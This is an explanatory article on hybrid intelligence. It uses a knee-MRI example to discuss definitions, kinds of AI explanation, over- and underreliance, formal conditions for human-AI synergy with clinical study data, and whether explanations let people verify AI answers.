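# Hybrid intelligence: can people evaluate AI explanations and act on them?

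## What hybrid intelligence means and what it asks of explanations

Hybrid intelligence is the combination of human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone, extending human abilities instead of replacing them. The term refers both to the systems and to the research field that designs them. For example, suppose a doctor and an AI each read MRI scans of injured knees to decide whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which connects the thighbone to the shinbone, is torn. If they make different mistakes and the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong, she will misread fewer knees with its help than either would alone. If she cannot tell, she may do no better than the AI, or worse.

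If the AI outputs only the word "torn", the doctor can compare it with her own reading, but when the two differ she has little to help her work out which is wrong. So designers often have the AI explain its answer, hoping the explanation will help the doctor judge it. Experiments can test whether explanations do improve people's judgment and whether people then act on it.

### Where the idea comes from

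Licklider (1960) described the idea before it was called hybrid intelligence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he imagined a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider, a psychologist, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data, plotting graphs and converting figures into comparable form. He expected the partnership to be temporary, since machines might well outdo the brain at most things eventually. He guessed that it would last 15 years, but said it could be 10 or 500.

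Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, adopted the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. Engelbart treated a trained person, together with language, methods and tools, as one system, and he wanted that system to show more intelligence than an unaided human could. Hybrid intelligence is a stricter standard because the human and the AI together must also do better than the AI alone. Say the doctor alone reads 85 knees in 100 correctly, the doctor with the AI reads 89, and the AI alone reads 92. The doctor with the AI meets Engelbart's standard by improving on the doctor alone, but falls short of hybrid intelligence because the hospital would get more correct readings from the AI alone.

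Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival traditions, with the computer as a colleague for Licklider and a tool for Engelbart. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman continues Engelbart's tradition when he urges designers to build "supertools" and stop talking about teammates. Tong thinks a team that believes it is building a tool will put human control and explainability first, while a team that believes it is building a partner may favour autonomy and fluent conversation. Authors also disagree about vocabulary, with some treating hybrid, augmented and symbiotic intelligence as near-synonyms and others warning against confusing them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes the related complaint that writers on hybrid intelligence waver between treating AI as an extension of a person's plans and treating it as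 an agent in its own right.

### Two definitions

Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, define the term as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than either could achieve alone and continuous improvement as each learns from the other. People and machines work on the task collectively, although their separate goals may diverge, as when a person teaches an AI adversarial tactics in a game. Both the system as a whole and each of its members improve over time.

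Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, ask for something that sounds stronger, namely reaching goals "that were unreachable by either humans or machines alone". They also include the purpose of augmenting people instead of replacing them, and they want ethical, legal and societal considerations to shape the design from the start. Part of their motive is a worry that people overestimate AI. AI systems of the time matched or beat experts only within a very narrow range, and users could easily deploy a system outside that range without noticing.

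The two conditions differ little in practice. Suppose a doctor alone gets 88 knees in 100 right, the AI alone 90, and the pair 94. This meets Dellermann and colleagues' condition of superior results. Whether it meets Akata and colleagues' condition depends on how the goal is worded, since both the doctor and the AI could already read knees, but neither could read them with 94 percent accuracy. Dellermann and colleagues themselves define "superior results" as a performance that no member could have achieved without the other. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, accept either version, asking whether a team can do what neither member could do alone "or achieve it significantly better". One large advantage of the comparative version is that an experimenter can measure it, using the accuracy of the person, of the AI and of the two together.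 When the two together are the most accurate, researchers speak of synergy.

The definition of hybrid intelligence also gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the person and the AI together have to outperform the improved AI working alone. Dellermann and colleagues argued for hybrid intelligence on the premise that artificial general intelligence was a long way off and that people would keep an advantage in flexibility, creativity and empathy. The definition does not depend on that forecast.

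The other real difference is that Akata and colleagues treat learning as a research problem for hybrid systems, whereas Dellermann and colleagues make it part of the definition. Their main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It learned from the moves of expert players, beat world-class professionals, and played moves so unexpected that the professionals changed their own style. This is a good example of people and machines teaching each other, but a weaker one of joint performance, since AlphaGo played those matches against people and not alongside them. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of work on mutual learning, collects definitions with a similar requirement that all members of a team, human and artificial, keep learning together and benefit from it. A single-session study can measure superior results, but it can hardly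 show that the doctor reads knee images better a year later. Some institutions have nonetheless adopted all of Dellermann and colleagues' conditions. The research centre behind Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence* page, for example, calls the term loosely defined and uses their three criteria to make it more precise.

### Neighbouring terms

The closest concept to hybrid intelligence is human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people help to build or improve a model. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two such roles: the expert who labels examples in active learning, in which the system picks the examples it most needs labels for, and the teacher who controls the whole learning process. A radiologist who marks torn ligaments on a thousand scans to train a model is in the loop in this sense. Dellermann and colleagues contrast this with the reverse arrangement,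 in which the AI supplies predictions for a decision the human makes. They see hybrid intelligence as deliberately dividing a complex task between people and machines, with both learning from doing it. Akata and colleagues distinguish hybrid intelligence from human-in-the-loop machine learning by its reciprocity.

"Human in the loop" can also mean a person who takes part in each decision of a finished system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a causal test for this. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the system produces decisions by default and she can step in to change or stop them. By this test, a doctor who has to sign every knee report is in the loop even if she signs without looking. Being in the loop therefore doesn't mean that she adds anything to the decision, and whether she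 does is the main question for hybrid intelligence.

Unlike hybrid intelligence, a "hybrid intelligent system" need not involve people. The term refers to software that combines several AI techniques, such as a neural network with fuzzy logic or hand-written symbolic rules.

Baum and Laux also use "hybrid intelligence" in a narrower sense, for cases where the human's judgment could not have the same content without the machine. Their example is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display and perceives tissue boundaries that she could not otherwise see. They call it complementary intelligence when a radiologist reviews a mammogram after an AI has flagged abnormalities, because she could have formed her judgment by independent means. The doctor with the knee scan would also be a case of complementary intelligence, while Akata and colleagues' definition could cover both kinds.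 Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system, and that thinking through the machine erodes this independence. An explanation that changes what the doctor sees on the scan may therefore help her but also make her less able to check the AI.

### Explanations as people give them

Akata and colleagues identify four challenges in building hybrid intelligence. Systems should be collaborative (work in synergy with people), adaptive (learn from people and their surroundings), responsible (behave ethically) and explainable. On explainability, they ask how people and AI systems can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies.

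They take as their model the everyday explanation of why a particular thing happened, rather than the general laws of science. Their account closely matches Miller's (2017) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

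Everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil. A doctor who asks why the AI answered "torn" probably has a foil in mind, such as "worn but intact", and an explanation that doesn't distinguish the two will not help her much. The philosophy is less settled than the AI literature sometimes suggests. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and holds that traditional theories could handle contrastive explanations even if it were. The paper still recommends them, partly because it is simpler to generate an explanation of one case than of a whole model.

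Explanations are also selective. People don't expect the complete chain of causes; they pick one or two, and cognitive biases influence which ones. Explanations are also social. The explainer passes knowledge to a listener in an interaction and fits the explanation to what she thinks the listener already believes. For example, a radiologist explains the same scan differently to a surgeon and to the patient.

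Miller also finds that causes explain better than probabilities, a point Akata and colleagues leave out of their summary. For example, most people will find "Most scans like this one show a tear" unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause.

These findings describe how people explain things to each other and what they find satisfying. A satisfying explanation may not help someone find errors. An explainer who selects one or two causes for "torn" may leave out the sign that counts against a tear. A bare probability satisfies nobody, but it might be what the doctor needs to decide how hard to look.

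### Kinds of explanation, on one knee

Suppose the AI answers "torn". The doctor could get any of the following with it.

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor sees |
| --- | --- |
| Feature importance | The scan with a coloured overlay on the areas that weighed most in the prediction |
| Similar past cases | Earlier scans that resemble this one, each with its confirmed diagnosis |
| Written rationale | A short text: the fibres break off near the thighbone, and the bone beside them shows bruising |
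| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text a language model produced before it answered |
| Retrieved source passage | A paragraph from a guideline or textbook on the signs of a tear |

One method that Akata and colleagues describe for producing feature-importance displays starts with the model's probability *p* for "torn". For each pixel *i* with brightness *xᵢ*, software calculates the derivative ∂*p*/∂*xᵢ*, which measures how much *p* changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter. Pixels with large derivatives get the strongest colour. This method works only for differentiable models, whose output changes smoothly with the input. Another method, LIME, works for any classifier. It varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds only for inputs close to this scan. Both methods show the doctor which parts of the scan affect the model's output, but not what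 the model detected there. An overlay on the ligament looks much the same whether the model is responding to a real break in the fibres or to blur from the patient moving.

Similar past cases let her compare the scan with others like it, provided that the software's measure of similarity reflects medically relevant features. A related technique finds the training examples that most influenced the prediction, which may not look similar to the scan. Counterfactual explanations answer the contrastive question directly by describing how the scan would have to differ for the AI to answer "intact".

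With language models, explanations increasingly take the form of text. A written rationale is often a post-hoc explanation, which the model produces after its answer to justify it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can run to many pages, including false starts. A retrieved passage comes from a source the AI didn't write, such as a guideline, so the doctor can look it up and confirm the wording, but she still has to decide whether the passage fits this patient's scan.

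### Describing, persuading, checking

An explanation may describe how the AI reached its answer, persuade the reader to accept it, or let the reader check it. Writers on explainable AI often fail to distinguish these functions, which causes much confusion.

A faithful explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Developers need faithful explanations to repair models. For example, if a faithful overlay on a knee scan highlights the hospital's label in the corner, the model has learned which hospital sees more patients with bad knees, and developers should retrain it. Akata and colleagues observe that many earlier studies of explainability looked at how users interact with a system and did not address faithfulness. An answer with a faithful explanation can still be wrong, because an AI can follow a bad method and report it accurately.

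Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, note that researchers have studied explanations as a way to establish trust since the early years of expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from stored expert knowledge. This use of explanations is fine when the system is right, but a fluent paragraph about broken fibres can be just as convincing when the fibres are whole. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues studied misleading explanations of this sort in an online survey experiment with 162 participants. They see the greatest danger in tasks where users find it hard to judge for themselves whether the system is correct.

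A verifiable explanation lets its reader check whether the answer is correct with less work than solving the problem. "The fibres break off near the thighbone" can do this if it directs the doctor to one image out of a hundred, where she can look for the break. The explanation need not be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. Even if the AI concluded "torn" from the bone bruise alone, the doctor has confirmed the answer if she sees the break.

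### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. The doctor relies on the AI appropriately when she avoids both. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, is one of several causes of overreliance. A doctor shows this bias if she sees intact fibres and still signs off on "torn". If she accepts a wrong "torn" because the scan is blurred and she has nothing else to go on, she has overrelied without showing automation bias.

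Reducing overreliance can increase underreliance, and vice versa. Suppose the AI misreads 10 of 100 knees. A doctor who accepts every answer overrelies 10 times, never underrelies, and misreads 10 knees. A more suspicious doctor catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but also overturns 12 correct answers, so she misreads 14.

This is why increasing trust is a poor goal in itself. Akata and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to communicate explanations so that they improve the user's trust. Dellermann and colleagues are more careful and ask for a balance between trust and distrust that avoids overreliance.

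### The claim of 2020

According to Akata and colleagues, studies "consistently show" that explanations significantly increase users' trust and also their ability to assess correctly whether an algorithmic decision is accurate. They gave no reference for this claim, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It is a good one to test, because hybrid intelligence depends on explanations helping people judge whether a decision is accurate.

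Studies also need to measure separately how often people accept an AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose doctors accept 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones without explanations, and 90 percent and 60 percent with them. The explanations have made the doctors trust the AI more but left them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 40 points to 30. An experimenter who measured only trust would miss this decline and report a success.

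By 2020 there was evidence for each half of the claim. For the stronger half, Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, reported a task-based experiment in which their justifications significantly helped people decide whether predictions were accurate. For trust, *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (2020) tested several displays of similar cases on 33 participants, and every display raised users' trust.

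The word "consistently" is harder to defend. Cau (2025) describes diverging results on which styles of explanation better help users assess an AI's output. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks developers use to compare AI systems rarely measure whether an explanation helps a person who shares the task. The claim therefore has to be tested in studies where people use an AI that is sometimes wrong.

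## When a person and an AI together outperform both

If a doctor and an AI agree on a knee diagnosis, she has little reason to change her answer. So whether the pair outperforms each of them alone depends mostly on what she does when they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this idea into exact conditions and compares them with seven clinical datasets.

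### Eight reliance patterns

Their framework covers tasks with two possible answers, such as "torn" and "intact". The doctor answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Three digits record, in order, whether her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer were right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight reliance patterns. For example, 011 means she was wrong at first, the AI was right, and she ended up right. The table shows how many times each pattern occurred among radiologists reading knee MRIs and among orthopedists looking for fractures in spinal X-rays.

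| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Both wrong, final answer wrong | 82 | 4 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final answer right | 1 | 10 |
| 010 | Doctor wrong, overrode a right AI | 238 | 9 |
| 011 | Doctor wrong, accepted a right AI | 46 | 38 |
| 100 | Doctor right, gave way to a wrong AI | 21 | 5 |
| 101 | Doctor right, overrode a wrong AI | 202 | 45 |
| 110 | Both right, final answer wrong | 11 | 16 |
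| 111 | Both right, final answer right | 947 | 161 |

Researchers give these patterns conflicting names, so the digits are safer to use. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the naming schemes. The pattern 011 is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, although a doctor who accepts correct advice hasn't over-relied in the ordinary sense.

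### The conditions for synergy

Human correction holds when the AI is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision sides with the doctor against it (Pr(101) > Pr(010)). Algorithmic correction holds when the doctor is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision sides with the AI against her (Pr(011) > Pr(100)).

Theorem 1 assumes that the doctor never abandons an answer she shares with the AI, so that 001 and 110 never occur. Synergy then appears exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. The proof takes two subtractions. The final answer is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111, so

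accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).

The same subtraction for the doctor gives

accuracy together − accuracy of the doctor = Pr(011) − Pr(100) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).

With 001 and 110 out of the picture, only the two correction terms remain.

Real doctors do sometimes abandon a shared answer. Theorem 4 allows for this. Write *d* for the net damage from abandoning shared answers, which is Pr(110) minus Pr(001). Synergy is then equivalent to two inequalities:

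Pr(101) − Pr(010) > *d*

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > *d*

Each kind of correction has to outweigh the damage. Both theorems rearrange the definition of synergy, so no data could refute them, but they help diagnose which kind of decision lowered a team's performance.

When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, as it now is on many tasks, any team that beats the AI also beats the doctor. So if she never abandons an answer she shares with the AI, synergy depends only on human correction.

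### Knees and spines

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on 120 MRI scans. They were right 76 percent of the time alone and 77 percent of the time with the AI, which was right 80 percent of the time on its own. Human correction failed because the radiologists made 238 bad overrides and only 202 good ones. Algorithmic correction held, with 46 good acceptances and 21 bad ones, so the radiologists did slightly better with the AI than without it.

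The orthopedists did much better. They scored 0.79 alone and the AI scored 0.78, but together they reached 0.88. They made 45 good overrides and 9 bad ones, a net gain of 36 from human correction. They also made 38 good acceptances and 5 bad ones, a net gain of 33 from algorithmic correction. These gains easily outweighed a net loss of 6 from cases where they abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, which was right 16 times and wrong 10 times.

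The two studies had similar room for improvement, so that does not explain the difference between them. In both, the doctor and the AI were wrong together on only about 5 percent of readings, so a doctor who always picked the right side of a disagreement would have scored about 0.95. The orthopedists picked the right side in 86 percent of disagreements and the radiologists in 49 percent, which is no better than chance. Both groups kept a correct first answer about nine times in ten when the AI contradicted it. When the AI contradicted a wrong first answer, the radiologists kept it 84 percent of the time and the orthopedists only 19 percent.

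However, the X-ray result is based on only 12 images. The totals are also puzzling. Seven orthopedists reading 12 images would produce 84 readings, but the table lists 288. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans would produce 1,440 readings, but the table lists 1,548. A nine-point gain on so few images needs to be replicated before hospitals design workflows around it.

### Seven datasets and the dominance trap

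Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets, and it is also the exception in pooled experiments. In five of the seven datasets, the AI was simulated, so the advice did not come from a working diagnostic system.

| Dataset | AI | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Good overrides (101) | Bad overrides (010) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
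| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | Simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

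Algorithmic correction held in all seven datasets. In the four without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap, in which a strong AI can prevent synergy "by eroding human corrective intervention". They advise designers to keep people actively involved even when the AI performs well.

The counts don't fit this explanation well. If a strong AI had made the doctors less willing to intervene, they should have accepted its answers too often. But in all four failed datasets, doctors who started out wrong rejected the AI's right answer more often than they accepted it. In the bleeding study, they rejected it 649 times and accepted it 376 times. Doctors in that study switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 75 times.

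Simple arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. When an AI is more accurate than a doctor, it is right in most of their disagreements. A doctor who keeps her own answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will make more bad overrides than good ones, however large that share is. To correct the AI overall, she has to be noticeably more likely to override it when it is wrong than when it is right.

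Seven datasets aren't enough to determine what causes synergy, because the AI's accuracy, the realism of its mistakes and the medical task all vary together. In all three cases of synergy, the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI, and two of those cases used the only real AI systems. A simulated AI's mistakes may also lack the signs that a doctor could learn to notice in a real AI's mistakes. Experiments that randomly assign clinicians to different kinds of advice can better separate these possible causes.

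### Why appropriate reliance is not enough

A doctor who accepted every right answer from the AI and rejected every wrong one would achieve synergy, as long as each was sometimes right where the other was wrong. Nobody manages this, so Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance by two weaker conditions. Doctors who start out wrong must accept right advice more often than they reject it, Pr(011) > Pr(010), and doctors who start out right must reject wrong advice more often than they accept it, Pr(101) > Pr(100).

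Appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor is wrong and the AI right 20 times, and she accepts its answer in 12 of them. She is right and the AI wrong 10 times, and she keeps her answer in 6. She makes the right choice in most cases of both kinds, so her reliance is appropriate. In another 65 cases both are right, and in 5 both are wrong. She ends up right in 83 cases, while the AI alone is right in 85, because she overrides it correctly 6 times and wrongly 8 times.

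Synergy also does not require appropriate reliance. In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors who started out wrong clearly underrelied on the AI, rejecting right advice 345 times and accepting it only 174 times. The doctors still achieved synergy because they made more good overrides than bad ones (494 versus 345) and more good acceptances than bad ones (174 versus 141).

Appropriate reliance does not always imply synergy. It depends on how the doctor does within each kind of disagreement, whereas synergy depends on how her gains in one kind compare with her losses in the other, and one kind may be far more common. If bad overrides and bad acceptances are equally frequent, appropriate reliance does imply synergy, provided that the doctor does no net harm when she abandons answers she shared with the AI.

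### Why oversight gets harder as AI improves

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a finding from any study, shows what a better AI demands of its reviewer. In a task with two answers, let the AI be wrong at rate *e*. A reviewer catches a share *s* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. With two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, so

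accuracy with the reviewer = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *s*·*e*.

The AI alone has accuracy 1 − *e*. The reviewer therefore helps only if

*s*·*e* > *f*·(1 − *e*).

This is the first inequality of Theorem 4 in different notation. In the table, the AI improves while the reviewer's skill stays fixed at *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05.

| AI error rate *e* | AI alone | AI with reviewer | Share of overrides that are right | Largest *f* at which she still helps |
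| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.920 | 80% | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.935 | 64% | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.943 | 46% | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.949 | 14% | 0.008 |

With the weakest AI, she raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92. With the strongest, she lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.95, though her skill is the same in both cases. She has no net effect when the AI's error rate *e* equals *f*/(*s* + *f*), or about 6 percent. Below that rate, she spoils more right answers than she corrects wrong ones.

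If the AI's error rate is 1 percent, a reviewer who catches every error still improves on the AI only if *f*, the share of right answers she wrongly changes, is about 1 percent or less. An explanation can therefore help as much by letting her quickly confirm right answers, which lowers *f*, as by exposing errors. With a very good AI, confirming right answers matters more.

The calculation assumes that *s* and *f* stay constant as errors become rarer, but they probably don't. In the annotation experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one version, they missed over half when 10 percent of items were targets. They also raised fewer false alarms. If reviewers treat AI errors the same way, *s* and *f* will both fall, and the net effect will depend on which falls faster.

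Reviewers also become more expensive to motivate as AI errors become rarer. Suppose an employer pays a reviewer for each correct final answer. Her effort changes the outcome only when the AI errs, so if errors become 20 times rarer, the reward per correct answer has to be 20 times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. Building on work by Bastani and Cachon, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove the general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends linearly on accuracy and reviewers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. Under more complex schemes that depend only on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as *e* approaches zero.

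Their remedy is to plant known AI errors among the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. In their model, a reviewer never overrides a right answer, so review can become too expensive but never harmful, whereas the inequality above allows for harm.

Reviewers also adjust their effort to how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI raises total output because she can spend less time on each project and finish more of them. If she overestimates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If she underestimates it, output still rises, but more slowly. The result comes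 from a model, not from observing workers, but it gives a reason to worry more about overestimating AI than about underestimating it.

### Limits on combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that settling disagreements with a rule such as following whoever is more confident can give less accurate answers than either the doctor or the AI alone. They assume that each states a calibrated probability, so that among the scans the doctor rates 80 percent likely to show a tear, 80 percent do. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer. They call a rule reliable if, whatever the mix of cases, it does at least as well as the *less* accurate of the two. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. The only real exception is that it may switch when the other party is completely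 certain.

An example built by their method shows how following the more confident party can fail. Of 76 knees, 62 are torn. The doctor and the AI each put the chance of a tear at 100 percent for 31 scans (all torn), 80 percent for 35 (28 torn) and 30 percent for 10 (3 torn). Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone gets 66 right. On every torn knee, exactly one of them is certain, and on every intact knee, one rates the scan at 80 percent and the other at 30. Following the more confident party therefore gets all 62 torn knees right and all 14 intact ones wrong, which is worse than either party alone. The rule fails because a party's 80 percent rating is accurate across all the scans that receive it, but none of those knees is torn when the other party's rating is 30 percent.

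This theorem applies even to rules that use a separate probability for every case, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as covering rules that consider only each party's overall accuracy. It shows that synergy can't be guaranteed, but combining the two parties' answers can still work when they err independently, or when someone has studied records of both parties' past answers and learned which to follow on which kind of case. The theorem also covers only two-answer tasks scored by plain accuracy. If the score is squared error, averaging the two probabilities is always reliable in Peng and colleagues' sense. A doctor can also look at the scan again, so she has more information than the two probabilities.

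*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates two findings by Donahue and colleagues, who compare the person's and the AI's average error rates on different types of case, such as clear and blurred scans. In their framework, synergy is impossible if each party's error rate is the same for every type, or if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

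Shared mistakes are a related obstacle, since a person and an AI that fail on the same cases never disagree about them. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give an exact correlation of errors above which no confidence-based rule can help. In their simplified formula, this threshold rises as the person and the AI become more accurate, but they also write that a near-perfect pair needs almost uncorrelated errors. Because these claims conflict, it is only safe to use the general finding that more correlated errors make it harder for a team to outperform its members.

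In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate the most that a given person and AI could gain by working together. This is the difference between a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and chooses between them. No real person choosing between the same two answers can beat the benchmark on average.

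They then split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. In the knee study, for example, the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 cases, took its side in 67 of them, and ended up right in 248. Had they still taken its side 67 times, but only when it was right, they would have been right in 290. Of their 259 wrong answers, 42 were therefore due to discrimination loss and 217 to reliance loss. The calculation relies on hindsight, which exaggerates what any doctor could have known, but it suggests that underreliance was the main problem.

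When this group reanalysed earlier experiments, the sources of loss varied. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment could hardly have produced synergy. In a study using law-school admission questions, participants beat the baseline but captured only a small part of the available gain. They sided with the AI too often, but this caused little of the loss; most came from trusting it on the wrong questions. Teaching people to trust an AI more or less overall would not have fixed that.

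The same framework shows a weakness in the usual way of counting overreliance, which can treat a sensible decision as an error. Suppose an AI is right on 95 percent of scans like the one a doctor is reading, and the doctor has no better evidence. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, but if the AI is wrong about this scan, the standard count records following it as overreliance.

An explanation computed from the scan and the AI's answer would be worthless to this ideal decision-maker, because it adds no information to what she already has. Such explanations can help real people only because people miss some of the information in the scan and the answer. A passage from a medical guideline could help even the ideal decision-maker, since it may contain information that is in neither.

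*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much useful information people fail to use. It estimates the best score anyone could reach from a person's decisions alone, and again from those decisions plus a further signal, such as the AI's prediction. The difference is the value that the signal could still add. In data on people judging whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the possible information value, and unaided people's judgments contained about 15 percent. The judgments of people who had seen the predictions contained about 30 percent, less than half of the value in the predictions.

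### Beyond right and wrong answers

Identifying reliance patterns requires a known right answer, and often there isn't one. Two good surgeons may disagree about whether to operate on a torn ligament, and a policy memo can't be scored as simply right or wrong. When there is a right answer, it usually becomes known only later. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is measured on past cases, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the scan in front of her. They would treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as proper validation and monitoring.

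Synergy also depends on how well the doctor and the AI perform alone. A poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together, but it is impossible with a perfect AI because nothing can beat a perfect score. A gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, even if the doctor spent an extra 15 minutes on each scan. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the size of the gain and the time and other resources it required. They add that the combination can do better across a whole dataset but worse for a group of patients within it.

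Most studies also measure performance over a single period, although working with an AI may change how well a doctor reads scans without it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodically testing people with the AI switched off and tracking their scores. These tests could detect a decline in a person's own skill even while the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone.

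Finally, the patterns treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose an AI reading 100 knee scans misses four tears and makes no other mistakes. With a doctor's help, it misses one tear but raises five false alarms. Accuracy falls from 96 to 94 percent, so there is no synergy. But if a missed tear does ten times the harm of a false alarm, total harm falls from 40 units to 15, so patients are better off with the doctor involved. The decision-theoretic framework can handle this case because it lets the analyst assign a different payoff to each kind of error.

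## What makes an explanation checkable

To know when to override an AI, a doctor needs a way to tell whether its answer is right for each scan. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps her only if it lets her check whether the AI is right, and that few explanations do. The argument covers only cases where one person makes a single decision with an AI's recommendation, and performance is judged by objective measures such as accuracy and speed.

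### The argument and its evidence

Fok and Weld's main premise is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe the model's process, for example by marking the words or pixels that most influenced the answer. Knowing that an AI's diagnosis depended on a particular ligament doesn't tell a doctor whether that ligament is torn. On this view, most explanations therefore don't improve decisions. Fok and Weld also think that in most tasks the answer is hard to check whatever the explanation, which would limit how much better explanations could help.

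As evidence, they sort 29 results from earlier experiments by whether, in their judgment, the explanations allowed verification. All five results with explanations that allowed it showed synergy. Of the other 24, most of which used feature-importance explanations, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three showed synergy, but it also appeared there when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

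This clean split calls for some caution because Fok and Weld knew the results when they made it. Two of the experiments asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave them the AI's written reasons. Fok and Weld class the fixed reasons, which failed, as uncheckable, and the interactive ones, which succeeded, as checkable. They may well be right, but the classification would be more convincing if it came from judges who had not seen the outcomes.

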